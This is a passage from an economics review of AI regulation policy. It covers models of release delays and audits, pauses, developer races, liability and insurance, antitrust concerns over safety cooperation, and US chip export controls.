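In this model, people learn about the danger just by waiting, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that harm shows up only when people use AI, and sooner the more they use it.

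Suppose AI brings a benefit of $1 billion in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does $2 billion of damage in each. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow AI if the chance of harm were below 50%. If use reveals the harm and the regulator can then stop it, allowing full use is worthwhile at any chance below 66%, because one bad period settles the question. (The January 2024 draft of the paper has a minus sign where this limit needs a plus, which would put it at 173%.)

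If adoption can't be reversed, Gans finds a reason for caution much like Acemoglu and Lensman's. With the same numbers, full use from the start is best only when the chance of harm is below 34%. At 50%, it is best to start at half scale and expand if no harm appears. Some early use is still worthwhile because the regulator would learn nothing without it.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Developers may need to study real conversations to discover that a chatbot encourages delusions, but they can then change the chatbot. Testers can check before release whether a model helps people make weapons, and learning this from use would mean waiting for an attack. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity. His argument is a good reason to look for ordinary harms after release, so that users don't have to wait for the model, but it gives little support for releasing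 a model that might help someone kill thousands of people.

### When developers and regulators disagree

Economists usually recommend making whoever harms outsiders pay for the harm. A developer that had to pay for all the damage its model did would have a financial reason to test the model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this can replace a government-imposed delay only if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

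Suppose a model would earn its developer $5 billion. The regulator expects it to do $8 billion of damage, but the developer expects $2 billion. Even if the developer must pay for all the damage afterward, it expects to come out $3 billion ahead, so it releases the model. The regulator expects society to lose $3 billion as a result.

The regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it would still test on more people than the regulator would like. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more, but it can't see what developers believe, and they would have a reason to pretend to be pessimists.

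Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage approval process. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it decides whether the developer may release the model widely or must withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Financial regulators already use similar tests. Since 2015, more than 50 have followed Britain in letting companies try new products on a few customers under supervision.

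When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented this work, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave its Claude Mythos model only to selected organizations. The case is imperfect because Anthropic also wanted those organizations to use the model to secure their own software. In June it announced a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic had voluntarily waited about two months, so the audit in the example might not add any delay for a model like this one.

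The proposal has two weaknesses. First, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are the optimists, and they measure success by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong, it will keep good models off the market, and nothing in the scheme corrects this. Second, a small test can miss a rare danger. If one user in a million would use a model for an attack, a test on 10,000 people has only about a 1% chance of including such a user. Having experts try to misuse the model would be a better test of that danger.

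### How much risk is growth worth?

The cost of delay is largest for people who expect AI to transform the economy. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction such people should accept. In the main thought experiment, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year if all goes well, but there is a chance that it kills everyone. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which:

(1 − risk) × value of life with AI = value of life without AI

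How much extinction risk people should accept for the growth AI could bring depends mostly on how much they enjoy becoming richer when they are already rich. Economists often assume "log utility", in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Growth of 10% a year for forty years is about five and a half doublings, so AI looks extremely valuable under this assumption. Jones finds that people should accept a 33% risk of extinction in return. Stanford GSB's account of the model gives the risk as 1% a year, which adds up to roughly the same figure over forty years.

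Under another common assumption, each doubling of consumption adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, so all future doublings together are worth no more than twice the first. The acceptable risk then drops to 2% or less, because people who already live well gain little from a third phone and need more years of life to enjoy what they have.

If AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, even very cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because a person who would die of cancer without AI has less to lose from it.

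The same reasoning can also weigh heavily against delay. About 3 million Americans die each year. If an AI system could halve that number as soon as it was released, each month of delay would lead to 125,000 more deaths. To save as many lives as it lost, a one-month delay would have to remove about a 1-in-2,700 chance that everyone dies, a much higher threshold than 1 in 650,000. No single release is likely to do so much so quickly, but anyone who cites future cures to argue against delay should say how many deaths they expect a particular model to prevent, and how soon.

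In Jones's model, the choice is between developing AI and stopping, and no one learns anything by waiting. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds a choice of how long to pause. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, the results showed that pausing for some time is best in certain cases.

### When a pause makes AI safer

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a pause more directly. (Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, is a different economist from Gans.) A developer divides its computing power among customers, making models more capable, and safety research. Part of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use and grows with every month. The rest comes from each step up to a stronger model. A pause stops the steps, but the existing model stays in use:

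value of a month's pause = share of danger that a month's research removes × danger still ahead − danger of standing still

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Li Gan uses this forecast and assumes that a month of safety research removes about 8% of all later danger. A one-month pause at the start then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%, and a twelve-month pause lowers it to 40%.

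The 40% is the AI Futures Project's guess about what strict regulation would achieve, not evidence that pauses work, and Li Gan chose the 8% to match it. The more useful result is that a pause helps most at the start and raises the risk after about month 16, because by then the existing model is dangerous and there is little future danger left for new knowledge to reduce. The best time to pause moves to about month 9 if stronger models make safety research much more productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date.

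The risk also depends on what developers do during the pause. If they move the computing power they had used to improve models into safety research, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk to 15% instead of 40%.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing AI development can be harmful. A slower pace throughout would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model. A complete one-year pause at the start would still lower the chance by about 5 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the developer would then pass quickly through the most dangerous stage. The pause helps only if this faster progress is not itself dangerous, and many people fear that it would be.

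Among plans that start with a period of pure safety research, Li Gan looks for the one that costs customers least while keeping the risk of catastrophe below about 5% a month. The best plan spends seven and a half months on that research and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe overall. Customers lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half of the value over the first two years. A government facing an election in those two years might consider the plan expensive.

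### Would a rival take the lead?

Opponents of delay often argue that a rival country would use the time to get ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that giving up safety rules for this reason makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows innovation, and winning the race without rules makes a country safer.

On the first point, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead that small does little to justify giving up safety rules, but it is also easier to lose. On the second, Abiri argues that good rules often help companies, for instance by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research is on environmental rules, and the review Abiri cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is a fair answer to people who say that any rule is ruinous, but it doesn't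 show that a month's delay does no harm.

The third point is the strongest. Getting ahead by skipping safety tests doesn't protect a country from its own models. If an American model helped terrorists engineer a virus, a lead over China would not protect Americans from it. But a government might still want the lead for military reasons, so the length of the delay matters.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026) estimates how long a leader can delay before a rival catches up. A rival six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely. At first the rival gets about four-fifths of its progress by copying the leader, but there is less to copy as the gap closes. The twelve-month figure is again a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Li Gan calculated the four-fifths from it. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

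On any of these figures, the leading developer would keep its lead after a one-month audit. The audit delays release while research continues, and a later release may even give rivals less to copy. If each audit also set research back by a month, six annual audits would set the leader back six months.

Longer delays by one country can increase global risk. In Li Gan's model, a monthly limit on risk slows the leader most near the end, when its AI models are most dangerous. The rival can then catch up at that stage, so global risk rises even as the leader's own AI models become safer.

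If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each has to be able to catch the other cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can reach the frontier. In Li Gan's example, monitoring stays affordable enough to sustain an agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which on these numbers would need much cheaper monitoring or a faster response to cheating. Joint safety research would help, but in the example it adds less than seven months.

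### Waiting to regulate

Governments can also delay AI rules instead of AI itself. In October 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026). He believes that much of the American economy ends up overregulated once rules arrive, and that overregulation will have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up".

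This resembles the argument for delaying AI, except that here the rule is what is hard to reverse. Cowen offered no data, but Gans cites some evidence that even the prospect of a rule can discourage innovation. In one study, patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. If a light rule tends to become a heavy one, estimates of its first-year effects understate its economic cost.

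The weakness of Cowen's argument is that too much regulation in 2050 doesn't make up for too little in 2027. Strict rules adopted later won't help someone killed in an AI-assisted attack next year. If the worry is that rules never go away, legislators can write an end date into the law. An audit requirement that expired after five years unless renewed would give them five years of evidence on what audits find and how long they take.

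## How competition changes what a safety rule achieves

The eight companies in the audit example compete with one another, and many of their customers are businesses that build products on their models. Each company would adjust to an audit rule and to how it expected the others to adjust. These reactions can make a rule more effective than one would expect from reading it, or leave products less safe than before.

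### Two companies and one danger

Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth $10 billion in profit. Each can test its model carefully or release it fast. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one is fast, it earns $8 billion and the careful one earns $2 billion. Each fast release also has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits. Their expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

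| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 5, B 5 | A 1.6, B 6.4 |
| A is fast | A 6.4, B 1.6 | A 3.2, B 3.2 |

A earns more by being fast whether B is careful ($6.4 billion against $5 billion) or fast ($3.2 billion against $1.6 billion). B faces the same choice, so both release fast and expect $3.2 billion each, although both would prefer the $5 billion they would each earn if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The chance of disaster is then 36%, and the table excludes the harm to anyone else.

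A law requiring both companies to test carefully would raise each one's expected profit by $1.8 billion, so a company can sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. A law that covered only A would reduce the chance of disaster to 20%, but halve A's expected profit and double B's.

The outcome changes if the danger is greater. If each fast release has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, a company that switches to fast releases while its rival stays careful expects to earn $4.8 billion instead of $5 billion, so two careful companies stay careful. But two fast companies also stay fast, because each expects to earn $1.8 billion and would expect only $1.2 billion if it alone became careful. Which outcome they get then depends on what each company expects the other to do.

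### Holding back without a law

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies that care only about profit could slow down without a government in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

Their model has two companies, each of which can change its speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the leading company gets ahead of it, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh summarize that risk in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two limits:

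lower limit = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper limit = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed, α is how fast a company's profit grows with its own progress, and β is how fast its profit shrinks with its rival's progress. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.

Below the lower limit, both companies earn more by racing than by holding back together, so they race. Between the limits, both prefer to hold back together and can do so, but they may also keep racing because neither gains by slowing down alone. Above the upper limit, a company would slow down even if its rival kept racing, so an unrestrained race can't last. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g were 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

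This result is more hopeful than the one in the table with a 20% risk, because these companies can watch each other and respond. A company that breaks away gains a lead, but it also sets off a race that lowers its later profits. In the middle range, a rule would need little enforcement, since it would mainly serve to convince each company that the other will comply. Below the lower limit, companies would resist the rule and try to get around it. Outsiders may still need the rule there, because the companies count only their own lost profits and not the harm a disaster would do to other people.

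Restraint also depends on how soon companies learn what their rivals have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company builds a model and when its rival learns of it. A longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead before anyone reacts, so in the middle range restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. An audit that promptly reported companies' internal capabilities could therefore slow a race even if it never found a dangerous model. The audit in the example would do less to slow a race because it covers only models ready for release.

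The result depends on both companies knowing how far safety research has progressed. It also covers only two companies, while the audit example has eight.

### More companies, more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study what happens as more companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, all the companies choose once, at the same time, how to divide a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. With more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe rises.

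Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. An invented example shows why. Seven companies are racing, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost an eighth company's owners $100 billion whether or not it takes part. If the eighth joins, the risk rises to 31%, but it has a one-in-eight chance of a $50 billion prize:

stay out: −30% × $100 billion = −$30 billion

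join: ⅛ × 69% × $50 billion − 31% × $100 billion ≈ −$26.7 billion

Joining is the better choice because staying out would remove only one percentage point of the danger.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk when the number of companies is below the same critical number, because each company can do more safety work, but they raise it when there are more companies than that. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few companies more dangerous. UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026) quotes Dziuda as favoring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Customers usually pay more when fewer companies compete, a cost the model leaves out. The researchers also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could encourage private companies to slow down.

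Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race, again starting from the AI Futures Project's forecast of development at full speed. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all the labs.

| Labs and rule | Computing power spent on capability | Months of development | Chance of catastrophe |
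|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, best common rule for the labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three labs, best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough to make up for a worse chance at the prize. With three labs, the required reduction is:

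3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

The monthly discount rate is 0.25%, and it counts three times because each lab bears only a third of the danger it adds. A month's lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by 7.5%. Each lab has two rivals, and the prize is half of the industry's value. Under a common rule, no lab gains or loses a lead, so the required reduction is only 0.25%.

Li Gan chose the 7.5%, rather than measuring it, so that three racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability, as in the forecast. The table therefore shows how much a common rule could achieve if labs race this hard, but not whether they do. The 69 months are not a recommendation either, because the rule maximizes the labs' joint value and ignores what customers lose by waiting.

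In this model, a rule that requires only safety work loses some of its effect. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the labs would also raise the share they devote to capability from 50% to 75%. Li Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord's safety audits could reduce the danger, but it sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

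The audit example has the same limitation. If all eight developers wait one month, nobody's lead changes, so no company loses customers to a less careful rival, but no company has a reason to slow down before the audit either. The rule could give them a reason by letting safer models pass sooner. In Li Gan's model, a developer that passed its audit two months faster than a rival would improve its odds against that rival by about 16%.

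The two papers differ on whether one company can get others to slow down by slowing down itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one company credibly promises to slow down, its rivals do too. In Li Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With the numbers above, rivals do not react to a small slowdown by one lab and only partly follow a large one. A developer that volunteers for a long audit therefore cannot count on its rivals to slow down with it.

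Li Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace set by the best common rule if each had to publish its capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, however, publication is delayed, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also covers only the risk of losing control of AI and leaves out the risk that criminals use what the labs publish.

### When a rule moves safety work to someone else

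In the racing models, the companies all do the same thing. But a hospital's note-taking software may come from a small company that adapted a large company's general-purpose model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) shows how a rule on the small company can make the final product less safe.

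A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the provider of the model, for the specialist that adapts it, or for both. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The provider then does its safety work, and the specialist adds more. Safer products earn more revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table uses the paper's numbers, with revenue split evenly throughout:

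| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist's product | Minimum of 0.5 for the provider's model and 1 for the specialist's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by provider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Provider's profit | 0.19 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so any work the provider skips makes the product less safe and costs it revenue. With a minimum of 0.49, the provider can do nothing and know that the specialist must still reach 0.49. It loses almost no revenue and saves all of its costs. (If the companies renegotiate the split after learning of the rule, as in the paper's own calculation, safety still falls to 0.49. The provider then does half of the work and takes all of the profit.)

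At an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to that minimum, so the worst rule lowers safety by a quarter. A lower minimum changes nothing, and one above 0.50 makes the product safer. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains that a "weak" rule requires no more than the companies would have achieved anyway. The popular compromise of writing current industry practice into law, but only for the companies that build applications, is risky because it would be a weak rule.

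Rules on both companies can double safety and make both richer. The companies could not reach this result through an informal agreement, because without a law the provider could not trust the specialist to keep its promise. Once the provider had added 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5, leaving the provider worse off than with no deal.

Tsoy finds no such backfire in a model where the provider does its safety work first and then negotiates a fee with each of several competing firms. The firms add their own safety work before they compete for customers. A weak safety rule on the firms changes nothing, and a strict one never reduces the provider's safety work.

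Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and to their not directly modeling competition and bargaining. They do include bargaining, but it comes before anyone has done any safety work. Two assumptions seem to matter most:

- **What the specialist does if the provider does less.** In Tsoy's model each unit of safety work costs a firm the same amount, so the firm has a target level and buys whatever the provider has not supplied. It would fill the gap even without a law. For Laufer and colleagues' specialist, each further unit costs more than the last, so it fills the gap only if a rule forces it to.
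- **When the companies agree on payment.** Tsoy's provider can charge more for a model that saves its customers safety work. Laufer and colleagues' provider has already agreed on its share, so doing less doesn't reduce that share.

Tsoy's formulas imply that a strict rule on the firms raises the provider's investment only if the provider was already doing all the safety work and the rule requires more than that. This is most likely when the provider serves many firms and has a strong bargaining position. If the firms were already adding to the provider's work, they do all the extra work the rule requires. A rule on the provider alone can fail to improve safety, because the firms cut back by as much as the provider adds until the provider's model alone exceeds their target.

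Neither paper uses company data, but such data could help decide between them. Researchers could compare firms that build similar products on safer and less safe models. If firms with less safe models do enough extra safety work to reach the same level of safety, Tsoy's model fits better. If firms do about the same amount of extra work whichever model they start with, Laufer and colleagues' warning deserves more weight.

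The disagreement matters most for ordinary faults such as bad advice. In both models, companies work on safety because it is profitable, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A provider that does nothing about a rare danger has no safety work to shift to its customers, so a weak rule on them can't make it do less. The European Union's AI Act has duties for both providers and their customers, but it relies more on providers until the postponed high-risk duties on many applications start.

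### Cheap computing power and the safety tax

Governments can also try to make safety cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study subsidies for computing power in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. They call the extra cost of a safe system, compared with an unsafe one that performs equally well, the "safety tax". Companies in their model buy computing power at the same time and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a company's chance of winning the race but can also make the system harder to keep safe.

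When the companies are alike, dearer computing power improves safety only if:

θ > safety elasticity ÷ performance elasticity

Here θ is the percentage by which a company's odds of avoiding a disaster fall when its performance rises by 1%. The two elasticities are the percentage by which those odds rise when the company devotes 1% more computing power to safety, and the percentage by which performance rises when it devotes 1% more to performance.

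Suppose both elasticities are 0.5 and a company has 9-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster. It then buys four times as much computing power and divides it as before, which doubles performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 13 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to about 6 to 1, because the difficulty of controlling the system grows faster than the extra safety work can offset. Nobody knows θ for future AI, so it is unclear whether a general subsidy would help.

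The effect of subsidizing one company is just as uncertain. A very large subsidy makes the company so sure of winning that it can concentrate on safety, but a small one may only intensify the race. When the safety tax is high, it is usually better to subsidize the more productive company than to help the less productive one catch up, because a close race makes both cut corners on safety. Favoring the more cautious company reliably helps only if it is *much* more cautious than its rivals. A government would need to know a great deal about the companies to choose well. Its subsidy might also create a monopoly, and the model leaves out the resulting harm to customers.

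Subsidizing safety work directly avoids some of these problems, but the subsidy has to go to the right company. In Tsoy's model, if the firms are adding to the provider's safety work, paying the provider to do more doesn't change the total amount of safety work, while paying the firms increases it. Officials would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult when the same experiment can serve both.

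A government could instead require developers to spend more computing power on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether that computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Customers get less service now in the first case and wait longer for better models in the second. In the main scenario, a lab reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% by diverting computing power from customers, mostly early on, and customers lose services worth about two months of use. But the model has only one lab, so it leaves out the faster racing that reduced the benefit of a safety requirement in Gan's other paper.

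### Making companies pay for disasters

Liability leaves companies free to choose their own precautions and makes them pay for the harm they cause. In the two-company table, a company with a fast rival gains $1.6 billion by being fast too. If it expected to pay more than $8 billion for a disaster it caused, the 20% risk would outweigh this gain, and it would be careful whatever its rival did.

But the disaster in that example wipes out the company's profits, so it might have nothing left to pay with. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance can help because the company pays the premium before any disaster. Suppose the law required $10 billion of cover, and insurers charged fast companies $2 billion and careful ones almost nothing. A fast company would then expect to earn $4.4 billion against a careful rival and $1.2 billion against a fast one. It would earn more in both cases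 by being careful, $5 billion and $1.6 billion respectively.

The premium encourages care only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones. If they charge everyone the same, a company can't lower its premium by being careful, and it no longer has to worry about paying damages. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. They can inspect a company, set conditions, refuse cover or pay for safety research. Insurers in some industries have done these things well, but in others they have charged too little to win customers or made only superficial checks.

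Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that harm outsiders, and proposes requiring it only for catastrophic risks at a few large developers. The law would encourage them to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so have a reason to monitor the other developers. The law would also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would still bear the risk itself.

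An insurer would probably have a stronger incentive to find dangers than the auditors in the example, since it would lose its own money if it missed one. But it would have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base its premiums. It would also have no financial incentive to prevent losses above the policy's limit. If a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and the policy covers $10 billion, the premium reflects a tenth of the harm. No insurer can compensate people for extinction. Liability and insurance therefore suit large but survivable accidents, and a government that fears something worse still needs rules that apply before the harm occurs.

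### When safety cooperation looks like collusion

A mutual insurer would bring rival developers together to agree on how careful each must be, and agreements between rivals draw antitrust scrutiny. Suppose the eight developers in the audit example agreed to hold every new model for a month. Users might not be able to tell this from an agreement to limit supply. They would lose the same $5 billion as under a law requiring the delay, but no agency would have checked whether the added safety justified the loss.

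On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

American law allows a company to watch a rival and choose to do the same. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's paper could hold back in this way without speaking to each other, although economists use similar reasoning to explain how rivals keep prices high without a formal cartel. The subscribers have to show there was an agreement, and public support for the same idea is weak evidence of one.

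Good intentions may not excuse an agreement among competitors. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court held that a group of competitors could not decide for itself that competition was too dangerous.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of work. Sharing a method for testing whether a model helps people make weapons has little effect on competition, but an agreement on release dates directly limits what customers can buy.

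The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would tell companies what the government considers acceptable, and it would be easier to withdraw than an exemption if companies abused it. But guidance would not stop customers from suing, as they did in the September case. A narrow exemption passed by Congress would give companies firmer protection against such suits.

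Companies trying to keep a race slow would benefit most from sharing what each has built and when it plans to release it, but a cartel would want the same information. Developers could instead give it to a regulator or an independent auditor, who would tell rivals only whether everyone was complying.

A legal requirement avoids much of the problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. They are also allowed to lobby for the law together. Some critics suspect that incumbents want such rules to protect their profits, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they have a more respectable motive, which is to relieve the pressure to cut corners. Because either motive can lead a company to support the same bill, legislators have to judge the bill by what it restricts. A rule that makes every developer wait for an audit, but leaves each free to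 set its own prices and improve its models in the meantime, does little to help companies form a cartel.

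## What chip export controls and tariffs do to trade and innovation

A government can regulate AI developers directly, as with an audit rule, or it can act on the chips they need. An export control restricts sales of a product to certain foreign buyers, and a tariff taxes imports. The United States uses both on AI chips. Export controls can be issued without the formal assessment that other rules get, so most estimates of their costs come from think tanks and academic economists.

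### What follows a ban on sales

Suppose an American company makes a million AI chips a year and sells them for $30,000 each, 800,000 at home and 200,000 in China. Its government then bans the sales to China, which bring in $6 billion a year.

The company loses the whole $6 billion only if nobody else wants those chips. If other customers are on a waiting list, it sells the chips to them and loses nothing. Between these extremes, it might have to cut its price by 10% to sell all one million chips, which would reduce its revenue by $3 billion. But its existing customers at home would save $2.4 billion of that, so most of the loss would be a transfer within the country.

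In China, chips become scarce and their price rises, say to $45,000. A smuggler who buys a chip for $30,000 can make $15,000, minus shipping and bribes, but risks prison. Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centers abroad. Smuggling weakens the control, but it also reduces the chipmaker's loss, because someone bought the smuggled chips from it first. An analyst who ignores smuggling will therefore overstate both the cost of the control and its effect on China.

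The higher price also helps Chinese chipmakers. A buyer who used to ignore a slower domestic chip will buy it if nothing better is available. The control then protects Chinese companies from foreign competition, much as a Chinese import ban would, and they can spend the extra income on designing better chips. The American company may have less to spend on research. Because of these two slow effects, some people who want the United States to stay ahead of China still oppose broad controls.

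### American rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. It still had more than six times the processing power of the best chip the government had previously approved, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

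In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, began case-by-case review of applications to export AI chips to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the conditions in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Exports can't exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the seller must certify that the exports won't reduce the supply for American buyers.

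These sales have since stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, or roughly 90,000 H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each. It then told investors it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

BIS (2026) says its new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to prevent companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license to send AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide computing power above a set limit, equal to about 760 H200s, to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms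 embargo. Most sales of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license too, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. The rule also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's plan for worldwide limits, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is around a million chips. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or canceled since the new rule. Some of that business may return, but cloud companies seem likely to bear much of the cost of closing the rental route.

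Chipmakers can help enforce export controls. Nvidia said on November 30 that it would make smaller cloud companies verify who uses its chips and where, as Stepansky (2026) reports in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*.

### The $77 billion estimate

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, estimates what American companies would lose if they could not sell any chips to China. ITIF presents this as a hypothetical extreme, since the actual controls cover mainly advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The estimate also covers ordinary memory, sensors and the cheap controllers found in cars and appliances.

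The calculation starts from 2024, when China bought $151.3 billion of chips and American companies supplied 50.7% of them. The American chip industry spent 17.7% of its revenue on research that year.

lost revenue: $151.3 billion × 50.7% ≈ $76.7 billion

lost research: $76.7 billion × 17.7% ≈ $13.6 billion

ITIF rounds these to $77 billion and $14 billion. It also estimates that the industry would support over 80,000 fewer jobs, which is again about what we would expect if jobs fell in proportion to revenue.

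The first result assumes American companies can't sell any of these chips elsewhere. Foreign rivals take over all the Chinese orders, with South Korean companies gaining $20.6 billion, European ones $15.3 billion and mainland Chinese ones only $9.1 billion. But a Korean memory maker whose factories are full can only supply China by turning other customers away, and American companies could then sell to those customers. The model adds the rivals' new sales in China without subtracting any sales they lose elsewhere.

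It also assumes that the United States doesn't use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which restricts foreign goods made with American technology. The United States does use that rule for AI chips. Applying it more widely would reduce rivals' gains and the number of chips China gets.

The second result assumes that research spending falls in proportion to revenue. ITIF considers this cautious, because companies that lose revenue usually also cut the share of revenue they spend on research. The industry's research share averaged 18.3% from 2015 to 2024, close to the 2024 figure, so research spending and revenue seem to move together over a decade. This may be partly because successful research brings in revenue.

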